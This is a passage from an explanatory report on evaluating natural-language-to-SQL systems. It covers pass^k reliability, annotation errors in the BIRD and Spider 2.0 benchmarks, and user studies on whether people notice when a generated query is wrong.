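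As with execution accuracy, only the outcome counts, so the model can cancel the orders one at a time or all at once. The comparison also catches unwanted changes anywhere in the tables. BIRD-Interact uses executable test cases, small programs written for each task, which catch an unwanted change only if their author wrote a check for it.

But the final state doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose the model cancels all three November orders, notices the mistake and restores orders 1042 and 1043 to their old statuses. The tables match, so it passes. In a real firm, Bell & Sons would already have received an email saying that an order they had paid for was cancelled. A model that skips a confirmation required by the firm's policy also passes if the manager would have said yes. And reading data doesn't change the tables, so comparing them cannot show that the model gave one customer's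 address to another.

The model's replies to the user also need a separate check. If it cancels the right order but says it cancelled three, the manager is misinformed even though the database is correct. Tau-bench partly covers this by checking that replies contain certain facts when a task requires them.

Coincidental matches are a risk here, as in tests of queries. The SQL that the model wrote in the first section does not exclude shipped orders. This makes no difference in the sample tables, because the only shipped order has a payment, but with real data the same statement could cancel an order that has already shipped.

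### Succeeding every time

A manager who cancels unpaid orders every month needs the front end to get it right every month. Tau-bench's designers therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

or 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would have to succeed 98.7% of the time on each attempt.

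Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task several times from the same starting data. If a model succeeds in *c* out of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass^2 score is the average of the estimates for each task. For example, if a model makes four attempts at a task and one fails, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 0.5.

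A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where someone can run ten attempts and keep the one that works, but not transactions such as cancelling orders, where that isn't possible.

Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a request once will often misunderstand it again. On tau-bench's shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It did so just under 25% of the time, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

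Two front ends with the same average success rate can differ in how easy they are to supervise. Suppose each handles ten kinds of request and succeeds 90% of the time overall. One always gets nine kinds right and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The other fails at random 10% of the time on each kind, so its pass^8 is 43%. The wholesaler could find the first one's weak spot in a morning of testing and send those requests to a person. With the second, a request that has worked before may still fail, and testing wouldn't show which requests to avoid.

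### Results from companies' own systems

Few companies publish how often their systems get real requests wrong. One detailed account is *RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (2025), in which Bin Vedat, Yarkan and colleagues describe a front end they built for the personnel records in a construction company's resource-planning system. The front end used GPT-4o and could only read data. Over the first six months of 2024, 47 employees asked it 2,847 questions in Turkish, Russian and English, and 7.5% of the queries failed.

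"Failed" here covers only technical errors (3.2% of all queries) and refusals based on company policy (4.3%), such as refusing to answer questions about salaries. The system was therefore working as intended in more than half of the failures. A query that ran but returned the wrong number of engineers counted as a success.

The study measured wrong answers separately, on 500 of the questions. The system's answers matched results worked out by two database administrators 90.7% of the time, but it is not clear what this is a percentage of. If it is all 500 questions, of which 92.5% produced a working query, about 2% of the questions got a wrong answer that looked normal. If it is only the queries that ran, about 9% of those queries gave such an answer.

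Other figures in the study are also slightly inconsistent. One passage attributes 27% of the failures to company policy, which would be 2% of all queries, not 4.3%. Another gives an average of 150 queries a day, or about 27,000 over the six months, but how the 2,847 relate to that total is unclear. The system was also weak at questions that combined several tables, so users may have learned to ask simpler ones.

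InfoQ's *从AI取数到智能分析* (2026), the text of a conference talk, describes how a team at a large Chinese company began in 2024, encouraged by scores of 85% to 91% on Spider. The team built a first version in under a week and tried it on a deliberately simple internal test. Fewer than 40% of the queries gave the right result, and only 50% to 60% were valid SQL. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the team has rebuilt the system several times.

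OpenAI has turned its internal tool into a product without publishing any accuracy figure. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that the company checks the product against its own internal tools. An OpenAI manager told Kerner that everyone at the company can now get answers to their data questions without help, but that doesn't show how many of the answers are right.

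The construction company's system and the Chinese team's first version only answered questions, so the wholesaler cannot use their results to estimate how often a front end would cancel the wrong orders.

### Why a company's own database is harder

Database size is part of the reason. With three tables, the front end can send the model the whole schema. The Chinese team had about a million tables in recent use, so their software had to pick a few that looked relevant to send to the model. Many tables were near-copies of one another, and the software often picked the wrong ones. Even a very good model can't use a table that isn't in the text it receives. OpenAI's internal tool covers 70,000 datasets, and the company found that locating the right table could take longer than the analysis.

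*CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at the search company Baidu, where frequent joins and very wide tables made the model's SQL less accurate. The system joins tables ahead of time so that the model can usually query just one table.

BIRD's scores with and without hints also give some idea of how much unwritten business rules matter. In March 2023, ChatGPT scored 39.3% with hints and 26.8% without them. In 2024, an IBM system scored 67.9% with hints and 57.1% without them. Real users do not attach the relevant rule to each question. At the construction company, "current staff" leaves out contractors unless the person asks for them, but this rule is not in the schema. Bin Vedat and colleagues had to write about 400 lines of instructions to cover the schema and such rules. The Chinese team's first version had no such instructions and produced queries that ran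 normally but calculated the wrong thing.

A model may also have seen a public test during training. Spider 2.0 published all its questions and correct results online in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems, and later advised against training models on the released SQL answers. Some of the rise to 90% may come from familiarity with these questions, although the scores alone cannot show how much. BIRD keeps its test answers secret for this reason, and BIRD-Interact sends its answers out only by email.

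However, familiarity does not explain every gap. The small model in *LuthorSQL* scored 8.6 points higher on BIRD's hidden questions than on the public ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorised the public set. The model's developers say they cannot explain the difference without seeing the hidden answers.

A firm can avoid all these problems by testing a system on its own tables, with questions from its own staff that have never been online, but it needs enough questions. The Chinese team's first internal test had only about fifty, and the team concluded that even a high score would not have made them confident enough to hand the system over to the business.

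## How far can the test scores be trusted?

Execution accuracy depends on the gold queries, which people write and sometimes get wrong. Researchers who audited questions from BIRD and Spider 2.0 found problems with more than half of them. Even when the gold query is right, comparing its results with those of the model's query can pass a wrong query or fail a correct one.

### When matching results mislead

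Suppose a test question about the wholesaler's sample tables is "How many customers ordered in November?" The gold query counts each customer once:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01';
```

The model leaves out `DISTINCT`, so its query counts orders. Three customers placed one order each in November, both queries return 3, and the model passes. A second November order from Harbour Café would have exposed the mistake:

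| Data | With `DISTINCT` | Without `DISTINCT` |
|---|---|---|
| Sample tables | 3 | 3 |
| Sample tables plus a second Harbour Café order | 3 | 4 |

Suppose instead that the benchmark's author forgot `DISTINCT`. With the extra order in the data, a model that correctly counts customers returns 3 and fails, while one that makes the same mistake passes.

A good query can also fail because of the columns it returns. When asked which orders are unpaid, a model might list the customers' names next to the order numbers, which a manager would probably prefer. If the gold query returns only the order numbers, the rows differ and the model scores 0.

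*Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that when the test data is sparse, many wrong queries return nothing and so match a gold query that also returns nothing. One remedy is to run the generated query and the gold query on several databases chosen to expose likely mistakes. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) introduced this method, and *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) reports that the original Spider benchmark uses it. BIRD compares the results on only one database.

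*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model-written queries that pass BIRD's own comparison also match the benchmark's reference, or "gold", queries on other data. For each pair of queries, the software searched for a database, with at most five rows in each table, on which the two gave different results. The test covered passing queries from ten systems. When only queries for which the software found no difference were counted as correct, the systems' scores fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. The top system, a version of CSC-SQL, fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and dropped to fourth place.

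Much of that fall was not the models' fault. Klopfenstein and colleagues went through 50 of the top system's queries by hand. The model was wrong in 26% of the cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others the gold query was at fault. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, and the gold query has this condition:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
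```

The author presumably wanted to exclude both codes, but the database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only the first code. The faulty query and the model's correct one happen to return the same date of birth. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's comparison even though their queries differed from the gold query. The gold query was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2.

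The software may also find a database that the schema allows but no real organisation would have, so some of the differences would never matter in practice.

Zhu and Choi found the same problem in training, where a program rewards a model each time its query returns the expected result. They report an average false positive rate of 32.8%, which in the usual sense of the term means that about a third of the wrong queries were rewarded.

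### The audit

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked questions from two benchmarks for annotation errors, which are faults in the question, the supporting note or the gold query. They examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's public development questions. They also examined the 121 questions with public gold queries among the 547 in Spider 2.0-Snow, the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0.

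In the first stage, the researchers used a checking agent, SAR-Agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model. For each question, the agent ran small queries on the database to test parts of the gold query, then wrote a report. In the second stage, two researchers independently checked the reasons given in every report of a fault, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. In the third stage, the researchers searched other questions about the same databases, including ones the agent had passed, for the kinds of fault they had already seen. For BIRD, they also added 161 faulty questions that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had reported in 2024.

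They found annotation errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 questions (62.8%). One question can have several kinds of fault:

| Kind of fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The gold query does not do what the question says | 77 | 37 |
| The gold query misreads the tables or the data in them | 152 | 44 |
| The gold query or the note is wrong about the subject | 28 | 9 |
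| The question is ambiguous or leaves the form of the answer unclear | 78 | 18 |
| **Questions with any fault** | **263** | **76** |

One Spider 2.0 question asks for a daily weather summary within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. Snowflake's function for making a point takes the longitude first, but the gold query gives the latitude first, so it searches north-western Ukraine instead. A model that put the coordinates in the right order would fail the question despite returning the correct weather.

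One question in the BIRD benchmark asks which state special schools have the most pupils in "grades 1 through 12". The accompanying note defines this as "K-12", and the gold query sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten pupils whom the question leaves out. A model that follows the note passes, but one that subtracts the kindergarten pupils may fail.

The largest group of faults came from misreading the data. In a database about an online forum, one table records who owns each post and another records who edited it. Six questions ask about a user's own posts, but their gold queries use the table of edits. In the schools database, the column `rtype` separates schools from school districts. The annotators had labelled this column not useful, so several gold queries about schools can count districts as well. Four Spider 2.0 queries leave out nearly all of the last day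 of a period, the same mistake that would leave out the wholesaler's orders from 30 November.

Some of the subject-matter faults are debatable. One note defines a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth, which Jin and colleagues count as an error because the result can be a year too high. A benchmark could reasonably define age that way, just as a firm can choose its own definition of "unpaid". But only 28 of the 263 faulty BIRD questions have this kind of fault, so excluding them would not change the total much.

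### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

The researchers then tested whether these faults affect the scores. They drew 100 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions at random and corrected the 48 that had errors, changing 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 notes. For six questions they also changed the data so that wrong queries would stop passing by coincidence. For example, they added a lap of just over eleven minutes to a database that stores lap times as text. A query that sorts the times as text wrongly ranks this lap as shorter than the two-minute laps.

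They ran 16 systems on both versions of the 100 questions. These were all the systems on BIRD's leaderboard that had public code and would run on the researchers' own machines. Twelve did better on the corrected version and four did worse. CHESS gained the most, going from 62% to 81%, a relative rise of 31%. SFT CodeS-15B lost the most, going from 56% to 52%, a relative fall of 7%. The order also changed a good deal:

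| System | Place on original questions | Place on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly, because the others gained more.

CHESS had often been right when the gold query was wrong. It went from fail to pass on 12 questions after the researchers changed only the gold query, and on 11 of them its original query matched the new gold query. In five of the 12, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. OpenSearch-SQL had benefited from the same mistake. Jin, Choi and colleagues report in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter first version of the audit, that it went from pass to fail on six questions when only the gold query changed, and that on four of them it had left out `DISTINCT`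 as the annotators had.

Models can learn such habits from faulty training data. Kang's slides for a talk on the audit, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*, describe training a small model on 164 BIRD questions, once with the original gold queries and once with corrected ones. The model trained on the originals scored about 5% lower and left out `DISTINCT` where it was needed. With only 91 test questions, that gap could be due to chance. Zhu and Choi give stronger evidence. They corrected 61% of the 2,500 BIRD training questions they checked, and a large model trained on these questions scored 11% to 16% higher than the same model trained on BIRD's original data.

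Part of the change in scores may also come from running each system twice. On the corrected questions, CHESS gained 26 and lost 4, which should have brought it to 84%. It scored three points lower than that, probably because it did worse on questions that nobody had changed.

### What the two correlations compare

Jin and colleagues summarise the changes in order with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

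$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's places in the two lists. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1, and unrelated lists give about 0.

The correlation of 0.85 is between the systems' rankings on the 100 sampled questions and on all 1,534, both in their original, uncorrected form. The high figure shows that the 100 questions were a fair sample, at least for ranking systems.

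The correlation of 0.32 is between the systems' rankings on the 100 original questions and their rankings on the same 100 after correction. The systems moved five places on average. If all 16 had moved exactly five places, the correlation would be 0.41, but some moved nine, which lowers it further.

With only sixteen systems, the correlation of 0.32 is imprecise. Two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 23% of the time, and a rough 95% range for the true value runs from −0.2 to 0.7. The corrections clearly changed the order of these systems, but the sample is too small to show how much such corrections change rankings in general.

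The corrected ranking also depends on which parts of the test are corrected. When people corrected only the gold queries and left the questions and notes alone, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one. So the wholesaler shouldn't simply replace BIRD's ranking with the corrected one, and a difference of one or two places on either list is weak evidence for choosing a product.

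### What the error rates do not show

The 52.8% is the share of test questions with a fault. It does not mean that models get half their answers wrong, or that half of the published scores are undeserved. A system can still pass a faulty question, and most of the 16 systems turned out to be better than their scores against BIRD's answer key.

The rate also includes questions that are merely ambiguous or don't specify the form of the answer. For seven Spider 2.0 questions, for instance, an answer is marked correct only if the query removes quotation marks from it, a requirement missing from the questions. The share of questions with wrong gold queries is smaller. The researchers published two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, and Zhu and Choi, whose report has the same four authors as the audit, counted the changes. The version that also corrects questions and notes has new gold queries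 for 26.5% of the questions, and the version that keeps the original wording has new ones for 16.1%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the random sample of 100, in which the researchers changed 41 gold queries. The two sets contain different questions, and the researchers may have been more willing to rewrite queries in one than in the other. A cautious estimate is that between a sixth and two fifths of BIRD's public gold queries needed changing.

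Jin and colleagues audited a copy of Spider 2.0 dated August 2025. The benchmark's team revised the gold queries on 29 October 2025, so the audited answer key is no longer in use. The first version of the audit gave an error rate of 66.1%, based on questions from before the team clarified some of the wording in July 2025. The 121 public questions may also differ from the other 426.

The audit also did not cover the hidden questions behind BIRD's official scores, which outsiders cannot check. There is some reason to think the answers to those questions contain fewer errors. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 294 development questions that nearly all of their ten systems failed, and suggested that faulty gold queries might prevent even a perfect system from scoring much above 80%. Yet data engineers and students scored 93% on the hidden questions, so either the hidden answers do contain fewer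 errors or those people shared the annotators' habits.

### Earlier audits and later corrections

BIRD's developers have cleaned the development questions more than once. Their website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, announced in September 2023 that they had checked every case and fixed all the errors they found. ChatGPT's score rose from 37.2% to 42.2% as a result, and GPT-4's from 46.4% to 49.2%.

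A few months later, *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues, 2024) still found faults in 52 of the 106 development questions about banking, including 22 wrong gold queries. One of these queries matched clients to accounts by district, so it paired each client with every account in the same district. In samples of 20 questions from each of four other subjects, 15% to 45% had faults. These counts include spelling mistakes, which a model should be able to handle.

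Wretblad and colleagues also re-tested a few systems, all using models that are now old. On the original banking questions, MAC-SQL did slightly better than the others. After they corrected the gold queries, it tied for last, behind GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt. In the later audit, MAC-SQL rose nine places after correction. The two studies used different questions and made different kinds of correction, but the contrast shows that one small corrected set is weak evidence of which system is better.

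BIRD's developers published another corrected version on 6 November 2025. According to the release notes (BIRD, 2025), five doctoral researchers led a review of every development question, with help from master's students and engineers with more than ten years' experience. They revised questions, notes and gold queries, and thanked Arcwise among others for its suggestions. They also described ambiguity as inherent in natural language, and planned to add a leaderboard version in which models can ask for clarification. Of the models they tested on the new version, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.0%, close to its 70.4% on the hidden questions.

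Other researchers have made their own corrections. *MCI-SQL* (2026) changed 412 of the 1,534 development questions, or 27%, about half the rate in the audit, partly because it left a gold query alone if a better one would return the same result. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports another round of corrections because the answer key was marking valid output as wrong. *Memo-SQL* (2026) gives results on the old questions because few others had yet published scores on BIRD's new version. A score on "BIRD's development set" can therefore refer to any of several answer keys, and two products' scores are comparable only if both used the same one.

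### Answers that go out of date

A gold answer can be right when someone records it and wrong a few months later. Some of Spider 2.0's databases are live, so their owners keep adding and changing data, while the recorded answers stay the same. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* describes how the company examined 32 of its own system's answers that did not match the benchmark's:

| Cause, according to the company | Answers |
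|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 |
| The query relied on features that Snowflake lacks or handles differently | 5 |
| The database was no longer available | 3 |
| The system's query was wrong | 4 |

In one case, a count of users had risen from 465 to 467. In others, the database keeps only recent records and no longer has the ones needed to answer the question. The company had an obvious interest in blaming the benchmark, but it published the full list of cases, so others can check them.

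Emergence AI then released its own version of the test, with 524 questions instead of 547. If the other 23 really have no stable answer, they make up 4% of the original test, and the same system could score higher or lower depending on the month someone tests it. That difference matters when the leading scores are around 90%.

In one of its four real errors, the system wrote the expected values into the SQL instead of looking them up in the tables. If those values had matched the recorded answer, a test that only compared results would have passed the query.

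The wholesaler would have the same problem with its own test. If the recorded answer to "Which of last month's orders are unpaid?" is order 1044, that answer becomes wrong when Harbour Café pays or the month changes. Running the test on a fixed copy of the tables, with a fixed date for "today", would prevent this.

### How well did the checking agent do?

The audit's checking agent flagged 274 of the BIRD questions, and Jin and colleagues confirmed 228 of the flags, a precision of 83%. On Spider 2.0, they confirmed 70 of 79, or 89%. They counted a flag as correct if at least one of the reasons in the agent's report held up, and they did not assess the corrected queries that the agent proposed. A report cost $0.44 on average for BIRD and $1.11 for Spider 2.0.

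Precision does not show how many faults the agent missed. Arcwise's list of 161 faulty BIRD questions gives some idea, because people made it without the agent. The agent found 138 of them, or 86%. If it found the same share of all faults, there would be about 266 faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev:

$$228 \div \frac{138}{161} \approx 266$$

This is very close to the 263 the audit found. But the calculation assumes that the agent and Arcwise's experts missed different things. Subtle faults are hard for both to find, so the true number is probably higher.

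Precision also depends on how common faults are. More than half of the BIRD questions were faulty, so even a checker that flagged questions at random would have been right about half the time. The agent found 87% of the known faults in BIRD and raised 46 false alarms, about one for every five of the 235 sound questions. If the wholesaler used a checker with those rates on 1,000 translations, of which 50 were wrong, it would catch about 43 of the wrong translations and flag about 186 good ones. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct, and staff might soon stop reading them. The agent's model is now old and a newer one may do better, but high precision on BIRD would still be weak evidence of high precision on a front end that is usually right.

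### The first reviewers knew SQL too

Reviewers checked both answer keys before publication. For BIRD, annotators worked independently, and an expert then reviewed the results. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second. The later audit still found faults in 62.8% of the public examples, so the team's reviewers had probably fixed the kinds of faults they knew how to look for and missed others.

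Unlike a manager at the wholesaler, the reviewers had the question, the SQL and the data in front of them, and nobody was waiting for an order to be cancelled. But they worked on databases about banks, schools and motor racing that they did not use in their jobs, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

Misreading the data was the most common fault in both benchmarks, and knowing SQL does not prevent it. Someone who ran the forum would know that a table of edits does not show who wrote a post. The wholesaler's accounts clerk likewise knows which payments have not cleared, but may not be able to tell whether a query counts them.

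## Do people notice when the translation is wrong?

People often do not notice, even when they know SQL and can see the query. It is harder to say how often they miss a mistake, because most researchers have only counted correct final answers. Few have recorded how many wrong queries people saw and how many they caught.

### Checking a model's SQL and writing it by hand

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025, heavily revised in November 2026), Ipeirotis and Zheng compared people using an interface that writes SQL with people writing it by hand. They hired 20 freelancers through Upwork, all of whom knew at least basic SQL. Ten used a commercial interface built on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the other ten wrote their own SQL in Snowflake. Everyone had the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark about books, geography and American legislators, with hints that named the columns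 to use.

The interface gave people a fair chance to catch mistakes. It showed the SQL next to the question and ran nothing until the user pressed a button. Users could edit the SQL, ask for a new version or type a correction in a chat.

| | With the interface | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
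| Error messages, empty results and missing answers | 27 | 15 |
| Wrong answers the researchers could not classify | 4 | 2 |

After adjusting for a few extremely slow tasks, Ipeirotis and Zheng estimate that the interface cut the time per task by 31%. The difference in accuracy is less certain. If the interface made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), and the data fit anything from a loss of 39 percentage points to a gain of 2. Timeouts on 11 of one person's 12 tasks also lowered the interface's score. Without that person, accuracy is 50% for the interface and 64% for the comparison.

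Plausible wrong answers matter most for oversight, because an error message or an empty table prompts a second look. If a manager received only the answers that looked normal, 34 of the 89 from people using the interface would be wrong (38%), compared with 26 of the 103 from people who wrote SQL by hand (25%). Timeouts hardly affect this comparison, since nobody would mistake a timeout for an answer, but with ten people in each group the difference could still be due to chance.

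Both groups produced correct answers at about the same rate, 4.6 an hour with the interface and 4.2 by hand. But the group with the interface also produced about 2.4 plausible wrong answers an hour, twice as many as the other group.

### Thirty-nine authors called Adam

One of the questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people with the interface submitted a query with a condition like this:

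```sql
WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
```

The percent signs stand for any text, so the condition also matches Abigail, Ansel and Douglas Adams. The query returns 39 instead of the correct answer, 21. Both numbers are believable for a database of books. All four people could read the SQL.

The same mistake would be easy to make at the wholesaler. If the manager asks to cancel Mill Bakery's orders and the model searches for customers whose names contain "Mill", it may also cancel orders from Windmill Catering.

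The question's hint, taken literally, excluded the author Adam-Troy Castro, whom the gold query counts. Six people, five of them writing by hand, followed the hint and were marked wrong. If their answers count as correct, the gap between the groups grows to 47% against 68%.

### Did they know when they were wrong?

Ipeirotis and Zheng asked everyone to talk while they worked, and 11 people left recordings clear enough to analyse. One person using the interface said, "Okay yes, the query given by the AI is correct", and then went on to verify it. Such remarks were a poor guide to whether people got the task right. With the interface, people got 57% of tasks right when they had expressed satisfaction and 38% when they had not, but with so few tasks that gap could easily be chance. For people writing queries by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%.

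Confusion was more informative. When people using the interface sounded confused during a task, they got it right 31% of the time, compared with 67% when they did not. A front end might identify users who need help better by detecting hesitation or repeated rewording than by asking whether the answer looks right, although four recorded users are too few to base a product on.

People in both groups checked the schema on nearly every task. Those writing SQL by hand mostly checked it before they started, while some of those using the interface checked only after the model had produced its SQL. Either way, whether someone had checked the schema did not indicate whether their answer was right.

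Unlike the wholesaler's manager, these participants could read SQL, which should have helped them notice errors. But they did not know the databases, and they had less reason than a manager to double-check, because they had no use for the answers and earned a flat $100 whether or not the answers were right. The hints also removed much of the ambiguity that real requests contain.

The experiment also did not measure how often users caught the model's errors, because the software did not save the model's first attempt at each query. A correct query could have been written by the model or repaired by the user, and some of the wrong queries may have been right until the user edited them.

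Readers may come across different figures in the study's first version, from November 2025, which reported that the interface raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. Ipeirotis and Zheng could not trace those figures to graded answers, so they reran every submitted query and rebuilt the analysis, and the estimated effect on accuracy reversed direction. They also withdrew their earlier results on trust and workload.

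### Explaining the query in plain language

A manager who cannot read SQL needs another way to check it. Li and Jagadish's NaLIR, built in 2014, long before today's language models, asks users a few limited questions about how to interpret their requests. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, people completed 88 of 98 tasks with NaLIR, compared with 56 using an ordinary search page.

Another approach is to turn the SQL back into English. In work by von Däniken and colleagues, the software writes a new question based only on the generated SQL, and the user says whether it means the same as the original question. They found that the user's reply was a good indicator of whether the SQL was correct.

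Explaining a longer query takes more than one sentence. *DIY* (Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021) splits the query into steps, explains each one, and lets people replace a wrong column or value using drop-down menus. Its study did not report how many tasks people got right. Later researchers rebuilt DIY to compare it with their own tools, STEPS and SQLucid, which let people rewrite the explanation itself.

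For the question "Which of last month's orders are unpaid?", an explanation of this kind might read:

1. Take the table of orders.
2. Keep the orders dated in November 2026.
3. Keep the orders whose number does not appear in the table of payments.
4. Return the order number.

A manager who counts part-paid orders as unpaid can see that step 3 is wrong and type a correction over it. The software then rewrites only that part of the SQL. Both tools produce the explanation with fixed rules, so it describes what the SQL does. A language model asked to explain its own query might instead paraphrase the manager's request, which would hide the mistake.

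The tests of these tools included many people who could not read SQL. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, tested STEPS with 24 people, 10 of whom had never used SQL. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, tested its successor with 30 people, half of whom were new to SQL. SQLucid also highlights the data that each step refers to, and shows the intermediate result when the user clicks on a step. Both studies used DIY and MISP, a system that asks multiple-choice questions, for comparison. The figures show how many of the finished tasks were correct:

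| Study | New tool | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS, 24 people | 86% | 68% | 57% |
| SQLucid, 30 people | 85% | 67% | 56% |

The two studies had very similar results, although largely the same researchers built both tools and ran both studies. With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL got an average of 5.4 of their 8 tasks right, and fluent SQL users got 5.9. With only five fluent users, the study could have missed a real difference, but being able to read SQL was clearly not essential.

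SQLucid's results also give a rough estimate of how often people caught wrong queries. The model's first query was wrong in about half of the tasks, whichever tool people used. Among the tasks they finished, 15% were still wrong with SQLucid, 33% with DIY and 44% with MISP. Assuming nobody made a correct query wrong, people found and fixed about 70% of the wrong queries with SQLucid, a little under 40% with DIY and 10% with MISP. The true rates are likely to be lower, because people skipped some tasks and ran out of time for others, and these probably included some of the worst queries.

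Those rates may also overstate how well people do in everyday work, because the model in the study was wrong so often. Someone who has just seen several bad queries is likely to read the next explanation carefully. Participants could also compare the steps with a written description of each task, whereas a manager has only an idea of what "unpaid" means and may not have thought about part-payments.

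Even an expert can approve a wrong step. In the SQLucid study, the first author used the tool on 100 tasks to test how well an ideal user could do, and got 89 right. Five of the 11 failures came from misunderstandings. In one, the query searched for people with the citizenship "French", but the database recorded it as "France".

### Confidence can rise faster than accuracy

People were also more confident in their answers with SQLucid, rating their confidence at 6.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.3 for DIY and 3.8 for MISP. Some of that confidence was justified, since they got more answers right.

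A smaller experiment suggests that some of it was not. Tian and colleagues gave eight people versions of SQLucid with and without its extra features:

| Version | Finished tasks that were correct |
|---|---|
| Written explanation only | 81.6% |
| With highlighted data | 83.1% |
| With intermediate results | 83.5% |
| With both | 84.3% |

Accuracy rose by less than three points from the plainest version to the fullest. Confidence differed much more clearly between versions and was highest with the fullest. The extra features saved time, and people finished more tasks with them. But a firm that chose between the versions by asking staff how confident they felt would overestimate how much safer the fullest one was.

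An average confidence rating of 6.4 doesn't show whether people feel less confident about wrong answers, because they could give every answer the same high rating. That comparison would be more useful than the average.

### Why other researchers found less benefit

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, found no clear benefit from tools meant to help people correct generated queries. They gave 26 people, whose SQL skills ranged from none to expert, queries that language-to-SQL models had got wrong. People fixed 55% of them by editing the SQL directly, 56% with a version of DIY, 60% with a diagram of the query, and 53% with MISP's dialogue. Differences this small would be common by chance (p = 0.82), and none of the tools saved time overall.

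This seems to contradict the SQLucid study, where people scored 67% with DIY, but the two scores have different starting points. A person who accepted every query would have scored about 48% in the SQLucid study and zero in the study by Ning and colleagues, where every query was wrong. Fixing 56% of those wrong queries is arguably the better result.

The task also depended less on noticing errors, because participants were there to repair queries. Most said DIY's step-by-step explanation helped them find the mistake, but they had more trouble fixing it. The drop-down menus could replace a column but could not add a missing condition, and the dialogue sometimes damaged a correct part of the query. One participant realised something was wrong when the result came back empty, a clue that the plausible wrong answers in the newer experiment did not give.

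Ning and colleagues also left out cases where a participant moved on without changing the query, which made up less than 10% of the data. Some of those people were probably stuck, but others may have thought the query was fine, and their cases would have been the most interesting for oversight.

A stronger model does not remove the problem. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to repair difficult queries that they knew were faulty. For most tasks, they could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. With the model, they finished 32 of the 43 tasks they attempted, 23 of them correctly. In the other nine, they were satisfied with a query that was still wrong, even though they knew to look for a mistake. Without the model, they finished 5 of 16 tasks and got one right.

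On its own, GPT-5.4 repaired these queries with 90% to 100% accuracy when it had the necessary information, but people often left that information out. In 33 of the 60 prompts that involved SQL, they gave the model all or part of the query without saying what it was supposed to do or what the tables contained. Some did this deliberately because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. That is reasonable for a student, but less so for someone about to cancel customers' orders. People spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the query and the task, and only 1.3 minutes checking a possible answer.

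The studies differ most in what people had in front of them at the start:

| Study | Queries wrong at the start | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | About half | 56% to 85%, depending on the tool |
| Ning and colleagues | All | 53% to 60%, depending on the tool |
| Sullivan and colleagues | All, and people knew it | 72% of tasks finished with the model |
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | Not recorded | 46% with the interface |

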